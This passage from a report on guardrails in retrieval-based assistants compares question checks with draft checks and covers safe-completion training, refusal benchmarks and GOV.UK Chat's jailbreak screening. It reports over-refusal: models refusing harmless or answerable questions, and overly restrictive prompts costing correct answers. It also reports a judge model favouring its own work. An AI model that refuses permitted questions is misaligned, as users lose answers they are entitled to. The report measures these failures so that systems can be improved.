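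The pattern was different for 1,569 harmless questions. The passages flipped about 14% of the verdicts on them, but two-thirds of these flips corrected a mistake. She et al. suggest that ordinary informative text pushes verdicts towards "safe", which reduces false alarms on harmless questions but also causes some harmful ones to be missed. This doesn't explain every result, because when they labelled 50 flips on answers to harmless questions, 62% had reversed a correct verdict.

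Two general remedies helped only a little. With more reasoning, the larger gpt-oss model flipped about 0.5 percentage points less often on questions and 1.5 points less often on answers. Telling the guardrails to ignore the passages reduced flips on answers for all five models and on questions for three. But for four of the five models, it also raised the share of question flips that went in the wrong direction.

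A simpler precaution is to give each check only the text it needs. The groundedness check should receive the passages, while a general safety check can judge the question and answer without them. Carolina Guide's Policy Guardrail already receives only the draft and the rules. It is unknown whether passages would interfere with a check on rules such as "never recommend courses", because She and colleagues tested only general categories of harm.

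Retrieved text can also make the answering model refuse harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, paired harmless questions with three, five or seven passages, some of them harmful. Across all these mixtures, Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the questions and Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Llama seldom refused when every passage was harmless, and refused more often as more of them were harmful. It refused chemistry questions most often, followed by medicine and law.

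The test set contained far more harmful text than a university's policy documents would, so the 53.4% does not predict the rate for such an assistant. The large gap between the models suggests that much depends on how their developers trained them to refuse. A similar error could still occur if a student asked how to report a laboratory accident and the search returned a list of dangerous chemical reactions. A check that looks only for unsupported claims would find none in the refusal and let it through. The operator should log the retrieved passages with every refusal, including those the answering model writes itself, so that staff can tell whether the documents lacked an answer or the model reacted to their content.

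## Early refusal compared with checks on the draft

A check on the question and a check on the draft prevent different failures, but each adds cost and wrongly stops some permitted questions. An operator has to decide how much to rely on each. The argument for refusing early has three premises:

1. Some harm occurs as soon as a system processes a question or searches for it, whatever it then answers.
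2. An early refusal saves the cost of a draft.
3. The question alone contains enough information to justify refusing.

The first premise clearly holds for personal data. GOV.UK Chat, a British government assistant that answers from official guidance, checks each question for patterns such as email addresses and card numbers, and rejects any match before storing the question or sending it to a model. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from October 2025, a later check would "very likely" stop any personal data missed by the first check from appearing in the answer. By then, the model would already have processed it.

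The saving in the second premise is mostly model time, since Carolina Guide takes 2.8 seconds on average to respond and spends less than 0.2 seconds of that on search. The third premise is the weakest, because a question like "What do most history students take next term?" breaks no rule, but the answer may become a course recommendation.

The argument for checking the draft also has three premises:

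1. Many violations exist only in the answer.
2. A check can recognise them there.
3. The system can repair a faulty draft, so the user still gets something useful.

The invented graduation fee is an example of the first. The second depends on which check is used, because the checks Yu and colleagues tested missed between 1% and 28% of faulty answers. The third holds when only part of the draft is bad, but if the whole draft is a course recommendation, deleting the violation leaves nothing.

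These arguments are compatible for most questions. They conflict when a question asks for something forbidden but could still be answered usefully within the rules. An early check refuses the electives question, while a draft check could pass an answer that lists the electives that count towards the student's degree and leaves the choice to the student and an adviser.

### Safe completions

OpenAI moved its safety training towards judging the answer when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models learned to decide from the request whether to comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with this approach, using two prompts that ask for the same technical figures for setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and refused the other, although only the wording differed.

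The new training teaches a model to choose among a direct answer, a "safe completion" that leaves out details that could do harm, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then rewards each response with

reward = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. Suppose a university trained a model in this way on its rule against recommending courses:

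| Response to the electives question | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends two electives | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Lists the electives that count and refers the student to an adviser | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Gives the same list and hints at the best choice | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A useful list earns a higher reward than a bare refusal, as intended. But the hint earns an even higher one, because when the scores are multiplied, enough helpfulness can outweigh a slight violation. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the policy, which this formula does not guarantee. An operator with a strict rule could set s to 0 for any violation, or check the answer separately.

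Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear, slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, and about as safe otherwise. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored over a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale, but a bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale by definition. Human reviewers judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

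This is good evidence that judging the output can make a model more helpful without making it less safe overall, although it comes from the company that sells the model. Guardrails are still needed because the training covers OpenAI's policy, not a university's, and changes the model that writes the answer without adding an independent check. The model also still has to judge the request to some extent, because it should refuse a user who states an intention to do harm, even if the information itself would be allowed.

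### Objections to safe completions

One objection is that the older refusals protected vulnerable users better. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to each of GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, as Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. CCDH judged 63 of GPT-5's responses harmful and 52 of GPT-4o's, according to Futurism. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarises CCDH's conclusion that safe completion prevents unsafe outputs less effectively than refusal did.

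The figures don't establish that conclusion. If the two sets of responses were independent samples, a difference this large could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.16), and the models differ in much more than their safety training. But Yuan and colleagues' results don't refute it either. The harm categories they report are illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, which leaves out self-harm, where a bare refusal is not clearly the safer choice. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), which trains a model to draft an answer and then check it, warns that outright refusal can be harmful in such cases.

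Another objection is that leaving out the details does not make an answer safe. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same but the apparent intent is harmless, unclear or malicious. They tested 20 models and sorted the responses to the unclear prompts by type:

| Type of response | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| General answer to the original request | 58% |
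| Direct answer to the original request | 52% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the request | 19% |

The models may have given general answers to the riskiest prompts, so the table does not show that being general made the answers worse. Still, a draft check should not pass an answer just because it is vague. "Students who dislike exams usually prefer the film course" is course advice, even though it doesn't tell this student which course to choose. A concrete list of electives that count towards the degree is safer.

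Judging the output did not make the models consistent either. When Uppaal and colleagues reworded the unclear prompts, the models responded safely to every version in 53% of the sets, unsafely to every version in 21%, and safely to some and unsafely to others in 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses. Its harm scores on unclear prompts differed from human scores by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, so the exact rates are uncertain.

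Models may also rarely produce safe completions. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which uses images, the GPT-5 models produced them most often, but only 7.9% of the time on average. As a compromise, *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes keeping the decision to refuse but making the refusal more useful by adding an explanation and constructive alternatives. This would suit the university, whose early check could refuse the electives question and still tell the student where to find the degree rules.

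### What two checks catch together

Suppose the university's assistant receives 1,000 questions, of which 100 are forbidden. The early check catches 80% of the forbidden questions and wrongly refuses 3% of the permitted ones. The draft check catches 70% and wrongly refuses 5%.

| Checks in use | Forbidden questions missed | Permitted questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Early check only | 100 × 0.20 = 20 | 900 × 0.03 = 27 |
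| Draft check only | 100 × 0.30 = 30 | 900 × 0.05 = 45 |
| Both, if their errors are independent | 100 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 6 | 900 × (1 − 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 71 |

Adding the draft check to the early one prevents 14 violations but causes 44 more false refusals, about three per violation prevented. That is worthwhile only if a violation does at least three times as much harm as a false refusal. It would be worthwhile for leaked personal data, but perhaps not for a hint about electives. The trade-off improves if the draft check repairs answers instead of withholding them, because the student may then lose only a sentence to a false alarm and not the whole answer, as happened with MARO's guard.

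Independent errors are an optimistic assumption. If both checks look for phrases such as "I recommend", a disguised request and a disguised recommendation may get past both. The number of violations that reach students is

20 × (1 − r)

where r is the share of the early check's misses that the draft check catches. In every row below, the draft check still catches 70 of the 100 forbidden questions when it runs alone.

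| r | Violations missed by both checks | Extra false refusals per violation prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (independent errors) | 6 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 10 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 14 | 7.3 |
| 0% | 20 | No violations prevented |

If r is 30%, the draft check prevents six violations instead of 14. An operator who tested each check separately would see the same results in every row, so measuring r requires running both checks on the same labelled questions. The checks may also refuse some of the same permitted questions, which would reduce the total number of false refusals. If the draft check rejected every permitted question that the early check refuses, that total would be 45 instead of 71.

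How much two checks overlap depends partly on why a model fails. Uppaal and colleagues took prompts that a model had answered unsafely and asked the same model how it should handle them, without showing it the earlier response. Sometimes the model chose an unrestricted answer, which suggests that it would also miss the problem if it screened the question. In other cases it chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had not done this when it first responded. GPT-5.4 more often failed in the second way, so a separate check might help it more than it would help a model that does not identify the risk.

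A draft check has an advantage over an early check, even if both use the same model, because the draft contains information that the question lacks. For example, an early check could pass the harmless-looking question "What do most history students take next term?", and a draft check could still catch the answer "I suggest the film course." An operator can make the two checks even less likely to miss the same problems by using different models or methods for each.

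### When the early check pays for itself

The early check stops 107 of the 1,000 questions, 80 correctly and 27 wrongly. Let e be its cost per question and D the cost of drafting and checking one answer. The check pays for itself when

1,000e < 107D, or e < 0.107D

so it must cost less than 10.7% of drafting plus checking. In general, if a share p of the questions is forbidden, and the check catches a share c of those and wrongly refuses a share f of the rest, the condition is

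e / D < pc + (1 − p)f

The formula counts false refusals as savings, so a check that wrongly refuses more questions can appear to save more. If only 1% of questions were forbidden, the same check would stop about 38 of 1,000, 30 of them permitted. Some students whose permitted questions were refused would reword them and ask again, which would use up part of the saving. If the operator counts only correct refusals, the limit falls from 10.7% to 8% in the original example, and from 3.8% to 0.8% when 1% of questions are forbidden.

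Saving money is seldom the main reason to have the check. Suppose the system already has the draft check and the errors are independent. Adding the early check reduces missed violations from 30 to 6 and increases false refusals from 45 to 71. If a violation does harm M and a false refusal does harm F, both measured in money, the early check is worth adding when

107D + 24M > 1,000e + 26F

If D is one cent and e is 0.2 cents, the early check costs 200 cents per 1,000 questions and saves 107. The net cost of 93 cents matters far less than 24 violations or 26 students who don't get an answer.

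### Showing text as it is written

Many assistants stream their answers, displaying each word as the model writes it. An early check is compatible with streaming because it can finish before any text appears, but a draft check needs the complete answer and so conflicts with streaming.

Suppose the model produces its first words after half a second and finishes after three seconds, and the draft check takes another second. The student can start reading after half a second without the check, but has to wait four seconds with it. An early check that takes half a second delays the first words by half a second, or not at all if it runs in parallel with the answering model.

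The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds GOV.UK Chat, reports in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that the system takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer. In tests, satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster answers, and users responded well to streaming. GDS has not yet adopted streaming because it would require substantially redesigning some guardrails.

As a compromise, the system could check each sentence before displaying it. The student could then read the graduation deadline while the model writes the next sentence, and the system could still stop the invented fee. But the check would run several times per answer, and it could miss violations that develop across sentences. For example, "Two electives fit your timetable" is harmless until the next sentence adds, "The second is the better choice." The system can't repair a sentence that the student has already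 read. An operator could therefore stream answers in which a violation would do little harm and hold back the others until the draft check finishes.

### Carolina Guide's guardrail test

Carolina Guide uses both kinds of check. In Torkian and Zhou's test, it refused 12 of 14 forbidden questions and answered 14 of 15 harmless ones, which gives a precision of 92% (12 of 13 refusals were correct) and a recall of 86%. With so few questions, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 96% for the share of forbidden questions refused, and from about 1% to 30% for the share of harmless questions refused.

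The precision also depends on the share of questions that are forbidden, which was almost half in the test. If 100 of 1,000 questions were forbidden and the error rates stayed the same, the system would correctly refuse about 86 forbidden questions and wrongly refuse 60 permitted ones, so precision would fall to 59%.

The 12 correct refusals are a combined total for the early check and the draft check. If the early check caught all 12, the draft check added nothing, but if it caught ten, the draft check caught two of the remaining four. Running the same questions with each check alone and then with both would show how much each one contributes. The test did not cover prompt injection or conversations of several turns, where a user might reach a forbidden request gradually.

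### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is a larger example of the same combination. GDS began developing it in 2023 and opened it to users of the government's phone app in March 2026. By the official launch in May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). In August, GDS still called the assistant experimental in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

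GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describe most of its parts:

| Part | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern check | The question | Rejects common forms of personal data without using a model |
| Jailbreak check | The question | Uses a model to detect attempts to trick the system |
| Router | The question | Chooses how to respond, for example to a greeting, a request for advice or a question about guidance |
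| Answering model | The question and retrieved guidance | Writes a full answer, or a partial one if the guidance is incomplete |
| Output check | The draft | Uses a model to look for violations of a numbered list of rules |

The designers define a set of response strategies, and the router model uses tool-calling to select the one that fits the user's intent. When the system can't fulfil a request, such as one for advice, the router can refuse early and is meant to offer the user a constructive way forward.

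GDS added the output check after deliberate attacks by testers exposed problems that it did not expect to solve by changing the answering prompt. GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024) records the options it considered in July 2024:

| Option | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Several checks, each with its own model call | Transparent and flexible | More tokens, delay and cost |
| One call that applies every rule | Faster and cheaper | Less transparent, and the complex prompt may fail |
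| A model trained for the task | Accurate and tailored | Needs a large training set and retraining |

GDS chose to combine the checks in one call to GPT-4o, which had performed well in tests and could be ready for the pilot. It considered some missed violations acceptable in a closed pilot but wanted to monitor the rate of false alarms. Separate checks can increase that rate. If five checks each wrongly flagged 2% of good answers, and their errors were independent, together they would flag 9.6%. By April 2026 the combined check also listed which numbered rules an answer had broken, so staff could see why it was rejected without running several checks.

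Most of the code is public, but GDS keeps the prompts private because its testing showed they would give an attacker a significant advantage. In two pilots with 26,000 questions, its guardrails stopped all 508 known attempts to trick the system. As with Carolina Guide, the total combines attempts stopped by the early checks with those stopped by the output check.

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the assistant answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate one, and 12 get none. Many of the inaccurate answers cover only part of the question, but these may still be more useful to some users than a refusal if the assistant identifies what is missing.

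Some errors are more serious. LITRG, a British group that explains tax to people on low incomes, tested the assistant in May 2026 (*The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026). When asked about giving a house to a sister, the assistant said no capital gains tax would be due, although such a gift can be taxable. LITRG's sample was small and covered only tax, so its results do not contradict the overall figure of 90%.

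No early check should have stopped that question, because it falls within the assistant's scope. The output check was also unlikely to catch the error if its rules resemble the examples GDS gives, such as personal data, illegal advice and political rhetoric. To catch it, the system would need to find the guidance on gifts and check the answer against it.

LITRG also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay their heating payment, and the assistant answered no. But the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income, and the question mentioned only a pension. The answer later suggested checking the limit, but a user who read only the first line would miss that suggestion. GDS had already enabled the assistant to ask clarifying questions, and asking about other income would have been better than refusing or confidently answering no.

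## How grounded answers and refusals are evaluated

An answer can be well supported but incomplete, or correct but expensive, so a single score isn't enough to evaluate a question-answering system. An evaluation should use at least eight separate measures.

| Measure | What it records | For the graduation question |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence recall | The share of the needed passages that the search returned | Did the search find the calendar entry? |
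| Correctness | Whether the statements in the answer are right | Is 1 March this year's deadline? |
| Completeness | The share of the required points that the answer covers | Does it give the deadline and point out the missing fee? |
| Groundedness | The share of claims that the retrieved passages support | Does some passage support each claim? |
| Citation support | The share of cited claims that the cited passage itself supports | Does the cited page contain the deadline? |
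| Correct refusal rate | The share of questions the system should refuse that it does refuse | Did it decline to give a fee? |
| False refusal rate | The share of answerable questions that it refuses | Did it withhold the deadline? |
| Cost | Model calls, tokens and time | How much searching and checking did it do? |

Groundedness and correctness are the easiest to confuse. Suppose the assistant answers the drop-deadline question with "The last day is 12 October." If this year's deadline is 9 October but the search returned last year's calendar, which gives 12 October, the answer is grounded but wrong. If the deadline is 12 October but the search returned only pages about tuition, the answer is correct but ungrounded, because the model guessed or remembered the date. In their evaluation of MARO, Khoeurn and colleagues scored the time period as a separate criterion, on which a figure from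 the wrong year gets zero even if a retrieved report contains it.

Evidence recall depends on how much of the returned text the evaluator counts. Khoeurn and colleagues also tested LightRAG, a system that searches a graph of linked facts. Its first five sources held 15% of the passages that the question writers had marked as evidence, compared with 48% for MARO. All the sources it returned held 59%, compared with 56% for MARO, but LightRAG returned about 19,200 characters per question and MARO about 3,400. Comparing equal amounts of text is fairer. LightRAG's first 3,000 characters held 29% of the marked passages, compared with 52% for MARO and 56% for the basic pipeline.

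The marking can also be incomplete. In the audit of 20 MARO answers, marked passages supported 24% of the claims, and unmarked retrieved passages supported another 55%. Low recall therefore doesn't prove that a system lacked evidence.

### Scores that make refusal worthwhile

Ordinary accuracy gives a wrong answer and a refusal the same score, zero. A system graded this way loses nothing by guessing. One remedy is to give one point for a correct answer, none for a refusal, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the operator requires. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

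p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 70% confident has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should refuse, while one that is 80% confident has an expected score of 0.2 and should answer. With t = 0.9, one wrong answer cancels out nine correct ones. The prompt should state the penalty, because a model can't adjust its caution to a penalty it hasn't been given.

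Two further measures describe the same trade-off without setting a penalty:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective error = wrong answers / questions answered

GDS's figures for GOV.UK Chat suggest a coverage of 88% and a selective error of about 10%.

Suppose that two systems each receive the same 100 questions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 70 |
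| Wrong answers | 15 | 5 |
| Refusals | 5 | 25 |
| Coverage | 95% | 75% |
| Selective error | 15.8% | 6.7% |
| Score with no penalty (t = 0) | 80 | 70 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | 65 | 65 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | 35 | 55 |

The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. System B may also be no better than System A at recognising its own mistakes, since it could be the same system with a stricter threshold. An evaluator can check this by raising System A's threshold until it also answers 75 questions, then comparing the errors.

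Every refusal scores zero under the penalty rule and lowers coverage, whether the system correctly declines the internship question or wrongly declines the drop-deadline question. The evaluator therefore needs the correct and false refusal rates as well. It also needs to count forbidden questions separately, because even accurate course advice breaks the university's rule.

### Tests of the answering model alone

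Some benchmarks give a model a question and fixed passages, so search plays no part. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, began with 100 questions that all the leading models in their study could answer from one passage. Language models then added a flaw to the question or the passage, following one of 176 written instructions. There are six kinds of flaw:

- an ambiguity
- a contradiction
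- missing information
- a false premise
- the wrong level of detail, such as a question about a city's average income when the passage gives only two people's salaries
- a request for an opinion that the facts can't settle

Each flaw comes in three strengths. The model should still answer at the lowest strength, but refuse and name the kind of flaw at the other two. A second set of tests gives the model ten passages per question.

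With one passage, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for a refusal. With ten passages, the best was DeepSeek-R1 at 47.4%. A refusal for the wrong reason counts as a failure, so the models declined more often than these scores suggest. The reason matters because the system should correct a false premise but ask the user about an ambiguity. Models too often gave missing information as the reason. When the passage had the wrong level of detail, the best model identified the problem only 31.1% of the time.

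Models that rarely answered unanswerable questions tended to refuse too many answerable ones. In the tests with one passage, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable questions but refused 62.8% of the answerable ones. For o4-mini, the figures were 21.5% and 17.8%. GPT-4o would probably refuse far fewer ordinary questions, because every "answerable" case in the test contains a mild flaw. Some test cases are also faulty. An expert who reviewed 180 from each set accepted 93.1% of those with one passage and 88.3% of those with ten.

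Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, also tested models on fixed passages. They wrote 54 answerable questions in Japanese about invented companies, products and people, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. Many require calculating, reading a table or using several documents. The test repeats all 54 with the supporting documents removed and adds six with contradictory or cut-off passages, for a total of 114 questions. There is also an English translation of the test.

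| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese: failed to abstain (of 60) | 3 | 6 |
| Japanese: abstained wrongly (of 54) | 8 | 2 |
| English: failed to abstain (of 60) | 2 | 4 |
| English: abstained wrongly (of 54) | 20 | 5 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of 15 models at abstaining, but it also had the highest average rate of wrong abstentions. In English, it avoided two more bad answers than GPT-5 but withheld 15 more answers that the documents supported. Translating the questions more than doubled its wrong abstentions, so a university that serves students in two languages should test in both languages.

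GPT-5 had the best overall score, 87.2% in each language. Itai and colleagues describe this score as the average of five categories, but their figures match an average weighted by the number of questions in each category, which makes abstention 38% of the score. With equal weights, o4-mini would lead on the Japanese questions, with 87.7% to GPT-5's 86.2%. The sample is too small to establish either ranking.

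Neither benchmark's results include a model released in 2026, so they are better evidence of how caution trades off against helpfulness than of how often the best current models fail.

### Tests of the whole system

A model that refuses well on fixed passages may still perform badly when a search supplies the wrong ones. Peng and colleagues built a test called UAEval4RAG that sends questions through the complete system, including its search. It writes unanswerable questions for any collection. To write one that the documents don't cover, it does the following:

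1. It takes key phrases from the documents.
2. It finds recent news articles about them.
3. A model writes a question and answer from an article.
4. The software searches the collection, and a model confirms that the retrieved passages don't contain the answer.

The other five types are questions with a missing detail, questions with a false premise, nonsense, requests for something the system can't produce (such as a photo), and harmful requests. A judge model decides whether each response is acceptable by the criteria for its type. The joint score is

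0.7 × correctness on answerable questions + 0.3 × acceptable share on unanswerable questions

Peng and colleagues suggest that operators choose their own weights. The table shows how increasingly restrictive prompts affect results with a GPT-4 model. TriviaQA's factual questions are simpler than MuSiQue's multi-step ones.

| Prompt | TriviaQA, correct | TriviaQA, acceptable | TriviaQA, joint | MuSiQue, correct | MuSiQue, acceptable | MuSiQue, joint |
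|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.0% | 53.2% | 77.6 | 49.0% | 61.7% | 52.8 |
| Restrictive | 88.4% | 84.3% | 87.2 | 44.0% | 85.8% | 56.5 |
| Most restrictive | 74.8% | 83.0% | 77.3 | 16.0% | 88.0% | 37.6 |

The first prompt change greatly improved the responses to unanswerable questions and lost few correct answers. The second lost many correct answers for almost no benefit. On MuSiQue, it lowered correctness by 28 percentage points and raised acceptability by only 2.2, which would be worthwhile only if unanswerable questions carried about 93% of the weight.

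The type of question also mattered. With GPT-4o on TriviaQA, responses were acceptable for 81% of questions outside the collection but only 17% of questions with a missing detail. An average over six equally common types is therefore a poor measure of a system whose users mostly ask one type.

Peng and colleagues also tried combinations of embedding model, search method, reranker and rewriting, and concluded that none is best for every collection. Their rankings are weak evidence for this, because the three best combinations on TriviaQA differ by at most 0.2 points on the joint score, while the sampling error with 500 answerable and 600 unanswerable questions is about one point.

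Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, applied the method for questions outside the collection to newer models, then made harder questions. Each harder question draws on up to six passages, at least one of them from an outside article, so the collection may hold part of the evidence. Systems using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-4o responded acceptably to 28% to 67% of the simpler questions and 23% to 28% of the harder ones.

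Some of the unacceptable responses were correct. The three models correctly answered 26 to 39% of the simpler questions and 12 to 19% of the harder ones, although the collection was supposed to lack the evidence. Liu and colleagues attribute this to knowledge from training. A benchmark should record correct answers from memory separately from invented ones, even if the operator wants neither.

Questions meant to require several documents may not actually require them. Liu and colleagues found that on an older benchmark, MultiHop-RAG, models could get up to 96.7% of their score without linking the documents. The highest figure on the new questions was 23.6%.

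### How grading changed MARO's result

Khoeurn and colleagues compared the correctness of MARO and the basic pipeline in 24 ways, varying the run, the answering model, the material shown to the judge and the set of questions. MARO had a reliable lead in only four of these comparisons, all of which used Qwen3 14B and only answerable questions. Its lead in completeness held in all 12 comparisons of that measure.

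The choice of questions reversed the result for the two simplified versions of MARO. The table gives each version's average lead over the basic pipeline in correctness, which is scored from 0 to 2.

| Version | 90 answerable questions | All 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full MARO | +0.141 | +0.060 |
| Simplified, embedding search | +0.100 | −0.037 |
| Simplified, with graph context | +0.093 | −0.010 |

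The basic pipeline refused all ten unanswerable questions, and a clean refusal earns full marks. The simplified version with embedding search scored about 1.27 points lower per question on those ten, which outweighed its lead of 0.1 points per question on the other 90. With these differences, it would score higher overall if fewer than about 7% of questions were unanswerable. The 10% share was chosen for the test, so the operator would need to know the share in real use. Whether the simplified versions rank above or below the basic pipeline is uncertain in either case, because all four of their intervals include zero.

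Letting the judge see the system's working records may also affect the scores. Khoeurn and colleagues had a judge model, Gemma 4 31B, grade 100 MARO answers twice, once with the Verifier's record among the stage records it could see and once without. Five of the answers received higher correctness scores when the record was present, and none received lower ones. The judge might be inconsistent, since nobody had it grade the same material twice. In that case, though, all five differences would point the same way only about one time in 16. Hiding the working records from the judge is an easy precaution.

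The judge was worse still at labelling refusals. Its labels matched those of human reviewers in 45 of 80 cases, while the keyword rule that Khoeurn and colleagues used for their refusal counts matched in 67. One reviewer at first thought the item was about whether a refusal would be appropriate, instead of whether the answer was a refusal, and the judge may have made the same mistake.

The evidence for the keyword rule is also limited. The 80 ratings covered only 20 answers, ten from each system. The rule labelled all ten of the basic pipeline's answers as refusals and none of MARO's, so the test shows little about whether it can separate refusals from hedges within one system. No person checked how the rule separates hedges from answers.

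Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Pairs of reviewers gave the same correctness score 51% of the time, and the judge matched reviewers 66% of the time. Judge models can differ just as widely. When four models vetted the ten-passage cases for RefusalBench, Amazon's Nova Pro approved 98.5% of the cases it had written, but the other models approved 55.5% of them. Nova Pro approved nearly every case it vetted, so general leniency probably explains much of the gap, which Muhamed and colleagues describe as bias towards its own work.

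### A sound comparison

Suppose the university wants to know whether its checks are worth keeping. A sound comparison would follow these steps:

1. Fix the prompts and thresholds before anyone writes the test questions. Khoeurn and colleagues last changed MARO's two weeks before drafting theirs.
2. Collect answerable, unanswerable and forbidden questions, including some that the documents partly cover, and report each group separately.
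3. Run every version on the same questions at least three times.
4. Give every version the same budget.
5. Label each response as a refusal, a hedge or an answer, on answerable and unanswerable questions alike.
6. Hide the system's name and working records from the judge, and compare a sample of its grades with human ones.
7. Switch off each check in turn.
8. Repeat the main comparison with a second answering model.

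Ten unanswerable questions are far too few to distinguish a correct refusal rate of 80% from one of 90%. The university would need about 200 questions for each version if it used separate samples. Using the same questions for both versions usually reduces that number, because differences in question difficulty cancel out. For each question, the evaluator averages the difference between the two versions over the runs, then averages the results over all the questions. The evaluator estimates the uncertainty by resampling the questions, not the runs.

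Pairing also shows how much a result depends on a few cases. On 62 of the 100 questions, MARO and the basic pipeline had the same average correctness over three runs. MARO did better on 23 of the others and worse on 15, a split that could easily arise by chance. Repeating the runs matters because MARO's lead was 0.150 in the first run, zero in the second and 0.030 in the third. The basic pipeline's score was the same in every run on 97 questions, while MARO's was the same on only 79, so most of the variation came from MARO.

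Tran and Kiela used an equal token budget to rule out the effect of extra computation. With an equal budget, the simpler system can spend as many tokens as the complex one, for example on another search or a second draft. If the extra tokens don't improve its results, the evaluator should also report the version that uses fewer tokens, and should either list token use beside each score or combine the two in a figure such as the ratio of tokens to correctness.

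Switching off one check at a time can mislead when two checks overlap. If both catch the same requests for course advice, removing either one changes nothing, and the university might conclude that it needs neither. Testing every combination of checks switched on and off avoids this mistake. With three checks, there are eight combinations to test.

The university can compare all eight combinations of checks on the same set of drafts. It can let every question through, have each check record its verdict without acting on it, and afterwards work out which answers each combination would have blocked. Random differences between runs then can't affect the comparison. MARO's standard version already saves the Verifier's verdict, so Khoeurn and colleagues could have tested the refusal guard this way. They generated new answers instead, and the version with the guard scored 0.12 lower than standard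 MARO in the first run but slightly higher in the next two. This method works only for checks that block a response. A check that rewrites the draft or starts another search changes what happens next, so the university would have to run those versions in full.
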